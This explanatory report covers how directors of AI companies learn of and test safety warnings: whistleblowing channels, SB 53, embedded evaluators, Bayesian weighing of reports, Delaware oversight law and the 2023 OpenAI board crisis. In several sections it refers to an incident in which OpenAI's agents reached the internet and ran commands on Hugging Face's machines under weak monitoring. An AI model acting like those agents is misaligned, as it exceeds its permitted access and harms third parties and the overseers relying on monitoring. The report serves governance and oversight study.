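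OpenAI aims to acknowledge a misconduct report within two business days and give an update within 30 days, but it sets out no such deadlines for other reports. If a researcher raises a safety concern anonymously, OpenAI promises to say when the review has ended. The researcher then has no stated way to appeal, according to the AI Whistleblower Initiative (AIWI). AIWI had evaluated the company's previous policy and discussed its findings with OpenAI's leadership. AIWI's *OpenAI Expands Their Raising Concerns Policy* (2026) still calls the new version the most comprehensive from any leading AI company and counts eight of AIWI's 13 recommendations as at least partly met.

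### When a complaint concerns the people who run the channel

Ilya Sutskever avoided every formal channel in 2023 because he expected Altman to make any discussion of Altman's removal disappear. AIWI points out that OpenAI's current published policy has no separate route for reports about senior leaders. OpenAI checks for conflicts of interest before it assigns a misconduct report to an investigator, but it is unclear how independent the Compliance team is from executives. The policy also does not name any director among the people who can receive a report.

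A couple of months earlier, OpenAI had described its system differently in a survey by the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that grades AI companies on safety. It said that staff could report to a board member or board committee, and that its whistleblowing function could investigate senior management and hire outside experts without anyone's approval. Anthropic, Google DeepMind and xAI gave the same answer about independence, according to the institute's *Indicator Whistleblowing policies* (2025). Nobody outside the companies has tested these claims.

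Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Officer is the executive who carries out the Responsible Scaling Policy, the company's rules for handling catastrophic risk, and he receives reports that the company has broken it. He also approves decisions to develop and release models, so an employee who thinks a release broke the rules may be complaining to the person who approved it. In the July 2026 version of the policy, Anthropic promises staff at least one alternative recipient, an executive who does not report to him. If a report concerns the officer's own conduct, the recipients must include a board member.

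The rule about conduct works well for an obvious case, such as a claim that the officer hid a test result. It is less clear whether the rule covers an employee's concern that the officer approved a release in good faith but on weak evidence. The employee may not want to accuse him of anything, and without an accusation her report may never reach the director.

A company could avoid much of this by having the firm that runs its hotline copy every safety report to an independent director as it arrives. Compliance would still do most of the work of handling reports, but would no longer be the only office that knew about them. The director would have to read many trivial complaints, and one more person could identify the reporter.

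### What SB 53 requires

California's SB 53 requires the largest developers to tell their directors about some reports, regardless of company policy. Under Section 1107.1(e) of the Labor Code, as reproduced by FindLaw, these developers must have an internal process that lets covered employees anonymously report, in good faith, dangers from catastrophic risks and violations of SB 53's transparency rules.

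The company must update the employee who made the report every month on its investigation and any action it has taken. At least once a quarter, it must share "the disclosures and responses" with its officers and directors, but it need not share them with an officer or director whom the employee has accused of wrongdoing.

The law's wording appears to entitle directors to the reports themselves, but Greenberg Traurig's guide for employers says that companies must share summaries. The difference could be large, because directors might learn from a one-line summary only that an employee had questioned an evaluation. A company could argue, though, that giving directors a fair summary also "shares" the report.

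Someone at the company also has to decide which reports qualify. If Compliance thinks the researcher's result does not amount to a catastrophic risk, it may treat her report as an ordinary concern and leave it out of the quarterly papers. The rule also may not cover emails and conversations outside the official process. The two OpenAI employees who emailed executives about weak monitoring before the Hugging Face attack would not necessarily have triggered it.

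The exception for accused leaders removes the company's duty to send them the report but does not forbid the company to send it. It also applies only if the employee alleges wrongdoing by the leader. Altman sits on the board of OpenAI's business, so he should normally receive the same quarterly reports as the other directors. An employee who wants to keep a safety warning from him would have to accuse him of wrongdoing.

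The law mentions only the developer's own officers and directors. If the developer is OpenAI Group, that leaves out two members of the SSC, Zico Kolter and Paul Christiano, who are only observers on its board. Anthropic's trustees are not directors either. Both companies can choose to send them the reports, and OpenAI's other directors could pass the reports on. For Google DeepMind, it is unclear whether the reports must go to Alphabet's board or only to the directors of a subsidiary.

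### Quarterly reports and monthly models

If a company sends reports to its directors quarterly, a report filed at a random time waits about six and a half weeks on average, and up to 13 weeks. A team at OpenAI had seen agents reach the internet by 26 May 2026, 46 days before the agents were running commands on Hugging Face's machines. If a team member had filed a report that day, and the company sent reports to directors every 91 days, it would have had about a 50% chance (46 / 91) of reaching them before the attack. With monthly delivery, it would have reached them in time regardless of which day of the month reports went out.

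Quarterly reporting was probably reasonable for the usual hotline complaints, such as false expense claims, which do little extra damage in six weeks. An AI company can train and start using a new version of a model in that time. The directors might then read a warning about a model that staff had already replaced, without learning whether the replacement had the same problem.

The quarterly deadline is a minimum, but section 1107.1 contains no faster rule for urgent reports. Anthropic promises to notify its board promptly if it finds that a report is substantiated and involves a material safety risk. That is better than waiting for the quarter to end, but the investigation has to finish first. If colleagues already use a model every day, directors may need to hear about a serious claim before anyone has confirmed it.

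Quarterly papers are still useful alongside urgent notices. Five reports about the same faulty monitor may each look minor on the day they arrive, but a director who reads them together in a quarterly paper is more likely to notice the pattern.

SB 53's monthly updates to an employee who reports a concern may help her more than the quarterly reports to directors help the board. The law also lets her report to the attorney general through a state hotline, so if the first update shows that the company has done nothing, she can do so before the directors have seen her report. AIWI found that OpenAI's policy does not mention the monthly updates, the quarterly reports or the annual notice of rights that SB 53 requires. OpenAI may do all of this in practice, but an employee reading the policy would not know to expect it.

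### OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind compared

The table compares the three companies' policies. It draws on documents from OpenAI and Anthropic, the Future of Life Institute's survey from late 2025, and a second assessment by AIWI, which covers Anthropic's separate policy on breaches of its scaling rules.

| | OpenAI | Anthropic | Google DeepMind |
|---|---|---|---|
| Public document | A 13-page policy on misconduct and AI safety | A policy on breaches of the Responsible Scaling Policy only | Google's general Code of Conduct |
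| Who may report | Employees, interns, contractors and others who provide services | Employees and board members, and apparently research partners and evaluators | Employees and the extended workforce |
| Who receives safety reports | Managers, or Compliance, directly or through the hotline | The Responsible Scaling Officer or another executive; a director too if the report is about the officer | Several offices, including a board member or committee, according to its survey answer |
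| What directors see | Safety concerns that Compliance decides to escalate | Quarterly updates on all reports, and prompt notice of serious confirmed ones | Not public |
| Published usage figures | None known | None known | None known |

Anthropic makes the firmest public promise of the three companies, because its quarterly updates to directors must include even reports that investigators could not substantiate. Directors would therefore at least know that someone had made a claim. But the updates can leave out details, and none of the three companies publicly promises to show directors the original reports.

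Anthropic's policy is also narrower than OpenAI's. It covers breaches of the Responsible Scaling Policy, and the company handles other misconduct under policies which AIWI says are unpublished. A researcher whose result breaks no rule in the scaling policy might not know which form to use.

Anthropic's staff can also get criticism to the directors without filing a complaint. Every three to six months the company writes a Risk Report on its models, and at least 200 employees see the unredacted final text. The company asks staff for comments on the draft, including on gaps in the evidence. After the chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer approve the report, they must send it to the board and the trustees with that feedback. The researcher could write that the report leaves out her March test, and the directors should receive her comment, though usually after the two executives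 have made their decision.

Google DeepMind gave the most generous answers in the survey. It said it acknowledges reports within seven days, gives updates within 30 and reaches an outcome within 90, and that staff may go to the company's leaders or to regulators if it misses those deadlines. It also said its whistleblowing function includes AI experts. Google described its policy as public and cited its Code of Conduct, but the Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Whistleblowing Policy Transparency* (2025) concluded that Google DeepMind had no public-facing whistleblowing policy. Outsiders therefore have little to compare its answers with.

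Without usage figures, nobody outside these companies can tell whether staff trust the channels. A company could publish how many safety reports it received in a year, how many it confirmed and how many reached a director, without revealing their contents.

### Stubben and Welch on hotline reports

Stubben and Welch (2020), in *Evidence on the Use and Efficacy of Internal Whistleblowing Systems*, found that a long list of complaints is more often a sign of a well-run company than of a badly run one. A board that gets usage figures may assume the opposite. The study analysed nearly two million internal reports at more than 1,000 listed American companies. Welch explained in Security Magazine that the data covered 2004 to 2017 and came from NAVEX, the largest provider of such systems. AIWI reports that Anthropic uses NAVEX for its anonymous channel.

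The researchers compared later lawsuits at companies whose staff used the system heavily and at companies whose staff used it little. In an article published by NAVEX Global (2018), they reported that an increase in use of one standard deviation was associated with 6.9% fewer lawsuits over three years and 20.4% lower settlement amounts. One standard deviation is roughly the difference between an average company and one that gets more reports than five out of six others.

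In *Internal Whistleblowing's Counterintuitive Impact on Lawsuits and Settlements* (2018), Stubben and Welch suggest that managers who hear about problems early can fix them before anyone sues. They compare a company with a family whose teenager brings problems to the dinner table. They also found that many executive teams aim for zero reports, which a company can easily achieve by not telling employees that the reporting system exists.

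Their results do not prove that more reporting reduces lawsuits. Suppose well-run companies receive 30 reports a year and face 8 lawsuits, while badly run ones receive 10 reports and face 12 lawsuits. Companies with more reports would face fewer lawsuits even if hotlines had no effect, and a badly run company that tripled its reports by advertising its hotline would still face 12. The researchers found that heavier users tended to be older and more profitable, so the companies differed in more than hotline use. NAVEX sells these systems and has an interest in the result, although the main paper appeared in an academic journal.

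The reports in the study were mostly about matters such as harassment, theft and accounting, and probably none of the lawsuits concerned a dangerous AI model. A director can still take the main finding as a warning not to be reassured by a lack of reports. If the hotline received 80 complaints about harassment last year and none about safety, employees evidently know it exists, and she could ask why nobody uses it to report safety concerns.

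### Evaluators inside the companies

Outside evaluators can find a dangerous capability without an employee reporting it. Until recently, they often tested only the finished model, shortly before its release. Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) argues that this is too late, because a model can do harm while the company uses it internally. The danger also depends partly on how the company monitors the model, which outsiders cannot learn from the model alone. Apollo says tests of the final version could not have caught the Hugging Face incident, which arose much earlier in development. Apollo is an evaluator and would benefit from more access, but the timing of the incident supports its argument.

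Embedded evaluators work inside the company with access similar to an employee's. Dario Amodei committed Anthropic to hosting them in September 2026, and Altman promised on 12 September that OpenAI would do the same. Six days later, more than 100 researchers and heads of organisations published conditions for such work in AI Evaluator Forum's *Minimum Conditions for Embedding Evaluators* (2026). They ask that evaluators keep full editorial control, have no other significant business with the company, and take no payment that depends on what they find. They also want companies to let evaluators disclose where their conclusions differ from those of the company's staff. That would be especially useful to directors, who otherwise tend to receive a single agreed account.

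Anthropic's first choice of evaluator, the consulting firm Accenture, did not meet all of these conditions. Accenture's AI business, Faculty, leads the work. Anthropic pays Accenture directly, and the two companies have run a joint business group since an agreement in December 2025, according to Tom's Guide's *OpenAI and Anthropic have a plan to stop AI from going rogue*. An evaluator with that much other business to lose may hesitate to tell the board something that management would prefer to leave out.

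METR, a nonprofit, is a more independent choice. On 15 October, Anthropic announced that it had started giving a METR team employee-like access and that METR would publish the results of its risk assessments. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) also names SecureBio as an evaluator and says the company is in early talks with others, including Hugging Face.

OpenAI acted later, signing agreements with METR, Apollo, Goodfire and Transluce on 16 November for what it called a first phase. It presented these as fulfilling the voluntary accord that AI companies had signed at the White House in September, and did not mention Altman's earlier promise. To thezvi, this suggests that OpenAI may be retreating from that promise, but he still welcomes the agreements and calls the four organisations credible.

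It is less clear how an evaluator's findings would reach a director. In October, evaluators' funding, access and reporting lines were unsettled, according to *AIs quiet safety gatekeepers are stepping into the spotlight*, a CNBC report reposted by Formosa Deportiva. An evaluator who reports to the executive in charge of safety adds little to what the board already hears, and if an evaluator publishes the findings instead, directors will eventually learn of them along with the public.

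Under Anthropic's rules, outside reviewers of its Risk Reports may receive a report up to a week after the board does and then have 30 days to comment. Directors could therefore have management's version for five weeks before they read an independent view. Anthropic says it will try to have the outside review finished first.

Embedded evaluators can also miss things. A small team cannot follow everything at a large AI company, and it depends on staff to explain what it finds. Evaluators spare employees the risk of reporting only if employees can talk to them safely, and staff may now be nervous about doing so. OpenAI's policy lists the "unauthorized creation/use of alternative communication channels" as an example of misconduct, and two of the three safety researchers it dismissed in the autumn of 2026 believe they lost their jobs because of how they communicated with evaluators.

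### METR and the Hugging Face attack

METR's August 2026 report on the Hugging Face attack, produced with Redwood Research, is an early test of what an outside investigator can learn. The investigators could read the agents' logs, including their written reasoning, and Tomek Korbak was their technical contact at OpenAI.

OpenAI decided how much METR's investigators could see, and Korbak had worried that it would be too little. In an open letter published in October, Korbak and his two dismissed colleagues called the investigation unprecedented and said that OpenAI was writing its internal policies as the work went on, according to Financial Express. METR therefore had no settled rules to cite when it wanted more access, and Korbak had none to show that his contact with the investigators was proper.

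The investigation also began after the attack. Logs can show what an agent did and some of its reasoning, but a director would also want to know who at the company had seen the warning signs and what they did about them. A month after METR's report, the New York Times revealed emails in which two employees had warned executives about poor monitoring. An investigator who reads only the agents' logs would not find those emails. METR proposes that future investigations include interviews with employees, who could disclose such warnings if they feel free to do so. METR is now investigating incidents at Anthropic, where its team has broader access.

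### Paul Christiano's seat

A board can also add a member who understands the evidence. Christiano worked on OpenAI's technical staff from 2017 to 2021 and now advises the US government on technology. He joined the OpenAI Foundation's board and the SSC in September 2026. A day later, he said the AI industry, including OpenAI, was not on track to bring the risk of losing control of AI down to an acceptable level, Raj reported.

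Christiano has one vote among several on the Foundation's board and on the SSC. He may attend and speak at meetings of OpenAI Group's board but not vote. If the Group's directors decided how fast to train the next model, he could argue against the plan in the meeting but would need the SSC or the Foundation to stop it.

His knowledge is most useful when a report is technical. If he saw the researcher's logs, he could judge for himself whether her tools were realistic and ask why the February team had given the model so few attempts. Most directors would have to ask an expert, who would probably be an employee. He could also spot a gap in a safety paper that looks complete to a layperson.

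But a director can't learn which tests exist from expertise alone. Christiano left OpenAI's staff before it built any of its current models, so he relies on the committee's papers and whatever employees choose to tell him. His public criticism may encourage worried staff to write to him, but by Adams and Ferreira's reasoning, it may also give executives a reason to tell him less.

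## How directors test a warning and act on it

A director who receives a warning about a model has to decide how seriously to take it before anyone has checked it. Employees can be wrong, and a mistaken warning may at first look just like an accurate one. Bayes' rule, the standard formula for revising a probability given new evidence, shows how much a warning should change the director's mind.

### What one report is worth

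The numbers in this example are invented. The chance that a model has a danger the directors don't know about is 5%. If the danger is real, there is a 30% chance that an insider reports it to the board. If there is no danger, there is a 3% chance that someone raises a false alarm.

Out of 2,000 such models, 100 are dangerous and 30 of those lead to a report. The other 1,900 lead to 57 false alarms. A director who receives a report is therefore looking at one of 87 cases, of which 30 are real, so the chance of danger is about 34%. As a formula:

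(0.05 × 0.3) / (0.05 × 0.3 + 0.95 × 0.03) = 0.34

The warning is still more likely wrong than right, but the danger is now about seven times as likely as before.

The effect of a second report is easier to calculate with odds. The odds of danger start at 1 to 19. A report is ten times as likely when the danger is real (30% against 3%), so the first report raises the odds to 10 to 19, or about 34%. If a second employee independently reports the same danger, the odds rise tenfold again to 100 to 19, or about 84%. But if she only heard about it from the first employee and would have repeated the claim whether or not it was true, the chance stays at about 34%.

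Many pairs of reports fall somewhere in between. Two researchers might run separate tests on the same badly configured copy of a network and make the same mistake. If that makes the second report only twice as likely when the danger is real as when it isn't, the chance that the danger is real rises to about 51%.

| What the director hears | Chance of a hidden danger |
|---|---|
| Nothing has happened yet | 5% |
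| One report | 34% |
| One report, at a company where false alarms are five times as common | 10% |
| Two reports, the second repeating the first | 34% |
| Two reports that share some of their evidence | 51% |
| Two independent reports | 84% |
| No report, when insiders report 30% of real dangers | 3.7% |
| No report, when insiders report 90% of real dangers | 0.5% |

The last two rows show that silence is reassuring only at a company where people usually speak up. If insiders report 30% of real dangers, 70 of the 100 dangerous models go unreported, so a director who hears nothing has learned very little. If they report 90%, only 10 go unreported. When a company frightens its staff, its directors miss some warnings and can also infer less from hearing none.

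No director knows the real percentages, but directors can still ask the two most important questions, which are how the employee knows what she claims and whether she would have made the same claim if it were false.

### Checking the 2023 memo

Most or all of the screenshots in Ilya Sutskever's 52-page memo about Sam Altman came from Mira Murati, though the memo could easily have seemed to draw on many people's reports. Ten allegations from one person are much weaker evidence than ten from different people, because a single misunderstanding or grudge could explain all of them.

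Some of the claims had passed through several people. The memo alleged that the start-up investor Y Combinator had pushed Altman out of an earlier job for similar behaviour. Sutskever heard this from Murati, who was describing a conversation with Brad Lightcap, another OpenAI executive. Sutskever did not check it with Lightcap. Paul Graham, who co-founded Y Combinator, later said publicly that it had not fired Altman.

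The memo suggested people the directors might talk to, including Bob McGrew, a research executive. Sutskever testified that he did not know whether they had followed up and had not discussed it with them. He had not spoken to Lightcap, Jason Kwon or Diane Yoon, who had sat in on Altman's meetings with Murati. When a lawyer asked why not, he said that it hadn't occurred to him and that he had fully believed Murati. He said he had since learned "the critical importance of firsthand knowledge for matters like this", and called second-hand knowledge "an invitation for further investigation".

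A director should also have considered what Sutskever wanted. He testified that he had been waiting to propose Altman's removal until most of the board was "not obviously friendly" with Altman. His claims could still be true, but someone who has spent a year considering a CEO's removal is likely to notice the evidence that supports it.

The evidence was better than the lack of checking suggests. A screenshot of Kwon's Slack message shows Kwon's own words, whoever supplied it, although Murati chose which messages to pass on. Sutskever had first-hand knowledge of at least one episode, in which he says Altman told him and the researcher Jakub Pachocki conflicting things about how the company would be run. The directors also had information that did not come from Murati, including the safety approvals that Helen Toner had looked up and the employee's remark to Tasha McCauley about the test in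 India. Those two items were probably stronger evidence than another twenty pages of Murati's screenshots would have been.

### Why the directors kept it secret

The directors had reasons not to question more people. Lightcap, Kwon and Yoon all worked for Altman, and any of them might have told him. The directors had only four votes and needed all of them, so Altman could keep his job by winning over one director. Interviews could also have exposed Murati, whom Altman had allegedly already pressed not to give the board feedback.

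McCauley's testimony helps explain why the directors did not simply ask Altman about the allegations. "We had real doubts that we could trust what the CEO was telling us," she said in a video deposition, according to Piedmont Exedra. Asking would have warned him without giving them an answer they could believe.

But secrecy kept Altman from correcting any mistake in the memo before the vote. He learned of his dismissal on a video call, according to Greg Brockman. The directors could have hired an outside law firm, bound by confidentiality, to study the documents and question Murati at length before approaching anyone else. Once the inquiry needed wider interviews, they could have put Altman on leave, which would have limited his influence over witnesses without deciding the case. This might have caused the same uproar, but the directors could have pointed to an independent inquiry. Sutskever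 testified that the process "was rushed" because the board was inexperienced.

### How to run an inquiry

Directors can check a warning about a dangerous capability by having someone repeat the test behind it, which they can't do when they investigate an executive's honesty. Suppose the researcher in the earlier invented example writes to a director in March about her test. He takes her message to the board's safety committee, which has the authority to hire lawyers and instruct management.

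The committee's lawyers first preserve the evidence. They tell the company to stop deleting logs and messages and to keep the exact version of the model she tested, along with the tools she gave it. This is urgent because staff may replace the model within weeks, and then nobody could repeat her test. The lawyers should also copy any disappearing messages that she or her colleagues sent.

Requesting records broadly can also protect her. If the lawyers request the logs of one test from one afternoon in March, management will know who complained, but requesting the logs of every hacking test since January reveals much less. Only one or two people should know her name. The committee can also instruct the company not to dismiss or discipline anyone on the evaluation teams without its approval. If only four people knew about the test, she should be warned before the inquiry begins that her colleagues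 may guess who complained.

The lawyers then interview people with first-hand knowledge, one at a time. These include the researcher, whoever built the copy of the network, and the staff who ran the official evaluation in February. The lawyers should ask each of them what they saw, what they only heard, and from whom. Otherwise, the directors can't tell whether three people who agree each saw the same thing or are repeating one person's account. The lawyers also have to explain that they represent the company, because an employee might otherwise think they represent her.

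Meanwhile, people who worked on neither test, preferably third-party evaluators, should repeat the experiment. They should run it both with her tools and with the February set-up, and decide beforehand how many attempts to make and what counts as success. Too few attempts could falsely reassure directors. If the model's true success rate is 40%, the rate in her test, three attempts would all fail about 22% of the time (0.6³), but ten would all fail only about 0.6% of the time (0.6¹⁰).

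Even a good retest doesn't settle the matter. Suppose the testers would find a real danger 80% of the time and wrongly report one 5% of the time. A positive result would raise the chance of a real danger from 34%, where it stood after one report, to about 89%. A negative result would lower it to about 10%, still twice what it was before the researcher wrote, because the testers may have missed something.

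The directors should hear management's side before they reach a conclusion, but after the lawyers have secured the logs and the main interviews. Executives may know facts that would change that conclusion, for example that the copied network lacked a defence every real one has, or that another team fixed the problem last week. The committee should also ask when each executive first heard of the March test and who decided to leave it out of the directors' papers. Written answers are best, because the directors can later compare them with the logs.

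The committee has to decide on the first day whether staff may keep using the model during the inquiry. It could restrict access to a few testers, cut the model off from the internet or delay the release. Suppose two weeks of restrictions would cost $10 million in lost work, and two weeks of unrestricted use would cause an average of $100 million in harm if the danger is real. Restrictions are then worth their cost whenever the chance of danger is above 10%. At 34%, they are clearly worth it, even though the warning is probably wrong. After a negative retest, the decision is very close, and the committee might let the researchers use the model again but keep it off the internet.

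### What Delaware law requires

Directors who ignore a warning could, in principle, have to pay damages themselves. The usual route is a derivative suit, in which shareholders sue directors or executives on the company's behalf. The shareholders must normally first ask the board to bring the case, unless they can show that most directors could not consider the request impartially.

The modern duty of oversight comes from a 1996 decision about Caremark, a health-care company that had paid more than $250 million in penalties and settlements, largely over payments to doctors who referred patients to it. Chancellor William Allen of the Delaware Court of Chancery, which hears corporate disputes, was reviewing a settlement under which Caremark's directors paid nothing and the company set up a compliance committee. The Delaware Supreme Court had said in 1963 that directors with no cause for suspicion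 need not "install and operate a corporate system of espionage", but Allen refused to read this as permission to have no reporting system. He wrote that directors must try in good faith to make sure the company has a way to bring them the information they need. He also wrote that a claim that directors failed in this duty is possibly the hardest in corporate law to win.

The Delaware Supreme Court adopted Allen's test in 2006. Shareholders have to show that directors acted in bad faith, not just carelessly. They can do this by proving that the directors made no attempt to set up a reporting system, or that they had one and consciously failed to monitor it. Delaware also allows companies to excuse directors from paying damages for carelessness, but not for disloyalty, which includes acting in bad faith.

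For years, these claims nearly always failed early. In *Marchand v. Barnhill* (Strine, 2019), the Delaware Supreme Court reversed the dismissal of one. The case concerned Blue Bell, an ice cream maker whose products caused a listeria outbreak in 2015 that killed three people. According to the complaint, inspectors had found problems at its plants since 2009, and in 2014 the company received ten positive tests for listeria. None of them appeared in the board's minutes. In September 2014, an executive told the directors that a recent sanitation audit had gone well.

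Blue Bell's directors argued that the company followed food safety regulations and that management reported to them on operations. Strine replied that compliance with routine rules did not show that the board had its own system for monitoring food safety. The board had no committee for the subject, no schedule for discussing it, and no rule requiring management to report on it. Food safety was central to the business because Blue Bell made little except ice cream. The decision only allowed the case to continue, and the company later settled for $60 million.

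The 2021 case against Boeing's directors is closer to whistleblowing. Two Boeing 737 MAX aircraft had crashed, one in October 2018 and one in March 2019, killing 346 people. Shareholders alleged that no board committee was responsible for aircraft safety and that the directors had no regular process for discussing it. Employees had complained to management about safety, but Boeing had no system to bring such complaints to the board. Vice Chancellor Morgan Zurn allowed the main claim against the directors to proceed. The parties settled for $237.5 million, which insurers paid, and Boeing agreed to create an ombudsperson programme for some employees with safety concerns.

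Executives can have a duty to pass warnings upwards. Laster (2023) held in *In re McDonald's Corporation Stockholder Derivative Litigation* that officers, meaning senior executives, owe a duty of oversight as directors do. Shareholders had accused the company's head of human resources, David Fairhurst, of allowing a culture that condoned sexual harassment. Goodwin (2023) explains that a chief executive's duty covers the whole company, while other officers are generally responsible for red flags in their own areas, though any officer may have to report a red flag that is prominent enough. The head of safety at an AI company might therefore have a legal duty to pass on the researcher's result if he is senior enough to count as an officer, but the researcher's manager probably would not.

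The McDonald's shareholders won that point, but the Delaware Court of Chancery dismissed their claims against the directors on 1 March 2023, according to Simpson Thacher's *Delaware Chancery Court Dismisses McDonald’s Derivative Lawsuit On Demand Futility Grounds* (2023). The court also dismissed the claim against Fairhurst, and its *Order Granting Dismissal Under Rule 23.1* notes that the shareholders had not first asked the board to sue him. The ruling on officers came from a trial court, so the Delaware Supreme Court could still take a different view.

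The dismissal helps directors judge how much they must do. The directors had known about harassment at the company, but they had responded with steps that included hiring consultants and introducing new training. *New McDonald's Opinion Provides Directors a Playbook for Responding to "Red Flags"* (Zalka, Pooler and Glasser, 2023) treats the decision as a guide for directors who face such allegations. Paul, Weiss' *Delaware Court of Chancery Dismisses Caremark Claims Against Directors* concludes that directors meet their duty if they make a good-faith effort to respond to reports of misconduct, even if the response does not work.

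### How high the bar is for AI companies

Courts have dismissed oversight claims after serious harm. Strine lists several, including cases about a bank that paid $50 million in fines, deaths and injuries among General Motors' customers, and billions of dollars that Citigroup lost on subprime mortgages. Each company had some system for telling the board about risks, and the shareholders could argue only that the system should have been better.

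OpenAI and Anthropic both have board committees for safety, so a shareholder would struggle to argue that either company's directors had made no attempt at oversight. A claim that they knowingly ignored a warning is more plausible. If a director never replies to the researcher's message, a shareholder can use that message to show that he knew. If the director asks for a retest, reads the result and wrongly decides that the model is safe, he is very unlikely to be liable.

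Courts have mostly applied the duty to breaches of the law, and have been reluctant to hold directors liable for failing to foresee a business risk, as in the Citigroup case. A model that can break into networks may be legal, so directors could argue that its dangers are also a business risk. This defence is weaker than it was in 2023, because California's SB 53 and the EU's AI Act now impose legal duties on the largest developers. A director who ignored evidence that the company's published safety statements were false would be ignoring a possible breach of the law.

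### Nonprofits and public benefit corporations

The OpenAI Foundation has no shareholders, so state attorneys general are the main people who can take its directors to court. Its directors must serve its mission, which can change how they should treat a warning. If executives skip a safety review and nothing goes wrong, a nonprofit that exists to make AI safe has arguably still failed at its purpose, while an ordinary company's shareholders would have lost nothing.

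David Schizer, a former dean of Columbia Law School, made a similar argument as an expert witness for Elon Musk. Musk alleged that Altman released GPT-4 Turbo without a safety review and falsely told others that it did not need one. Schizer said that if this was true, the board could not accept it even if the model turned out to be safe. According to Piedmont Exedra, Musk's side paid Schizer $1,500 an hour, and he took the facts as Musk's lawyer presented them. His opinion about what a board should do is therefore not evidence of what Altman did.

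Directors of public benefit corporations, such as Anthropic and OpenAI's business, also have the ordinary duty of oversight. Their duty to balance shareholders' returns against the public benefit and the interests of people the company affects protects them legally if they hold back a profitable model. Someone whose computer the model attacks cannot sue them for getting the balance wrong, but shareholders can if they own at least 2% of the shares or, at a listed company, shares worth $2 million if that is less. Anthropic listed in November 2026, so many investors could meet that condition, although courts defer to directors who are well informed and have no conflict of interest.

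OpenAI Group's directors must follow a stricter rule on safety. Delaware's attorney general, Kathy Jennings, agreed not to oppose the company's 2025 reorganisation on the condition, among others, that directors consider only the mission, not shareholders' returns, on questions of safety and security. If the researcher worked there, her director could not lawfully weigh what a delay would cost investors against the danger she described.

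### Why the directors lost control in 2023

OpenAI's directors used their legal power to dismiss Altman. More than 700 of the company's roughly 770 employees then signed a letter threatening to leave for Microsoft, which had offered them jobs, unless the directors reinstated him and resigned. On 21 November, four days after the dismissal, the company announced an agreement for his return.

Sutskever, who had wanted the dismissal more than anyone, also signed the letter. He testified that he was trying to keep the company from being destroyed (Ortutay and O'Brien, 2026, *Sam Altman defends himself as a ‘honest and trustworthy businessperson’*). In his earlier deposition, he said he had not expected the staff to feel strongly either way.

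The employees knew far less than the directors, who had Sutskever's memo and years of experience with Altman. The employees had a short statement that he had not been consistently candid. McCauley testified that the directors heard reports of Altman and Brockman phoning staff to tell them, "There's been an evil coup." The directors kept quiet to protect Murati, so the staff heard mostly Altman's side. Employees also had money at stake, because a planned share sale that valued OpenAI at about $86 billion would probably have collapsed if most of them had left.

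The directors also disagreed about whether they were willing to let the company be destroyed. Sutskever recalled a meeting at which executives warned that OpenAI would be destroyed if Altman did not return, and that this would be inconsistent with its mission. He recalled Toner answering that it would be consistent. A board that believes this and is ready to act on it is hard to threaten with resignations. Sutskever could imagine extreme circumstances in which Toner would be right, but thought she was definitely wrong in November 2023.

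The directors do not seem to have settled on a long-term plan before the vote. Murati, their first choice as interim chief executive, soon wanted Altman back, and within three days they replaced her with Emmett Shear, a former head of the streaming site Twitch. Sutskever testified that over the same weekend the board discussed a merger that would have put Anthropic's leaders in charge of OpenAI. He opposed it and remembered the other directors as much more supportive, but practical obstacles ended the talks almost at once.

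Better evidence might not have prevented the decision from being reversed. The directors could dismiss a chief executive, but they could not make researchers stay, and OpenAI depended on Microsoft for money and computing power. They would have needed a successor who knew and accepted their reasons, and an explanation that staff and Microsoft could believe. An outside law firm's findings might have provided that explanation without naming Murati.

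Employees give up much less when directors restrict access to a model or delay its release, because they keep their jobs, their shares and their chief executive. OpenAI's decision in September 2026 not to release GPT-6.1 Astra is not known to have provoked any threat of mass resignation. But management announced that decision itself, and directors who imposed a delay on an unwilling chief executive would still need his engineers to carry it out.
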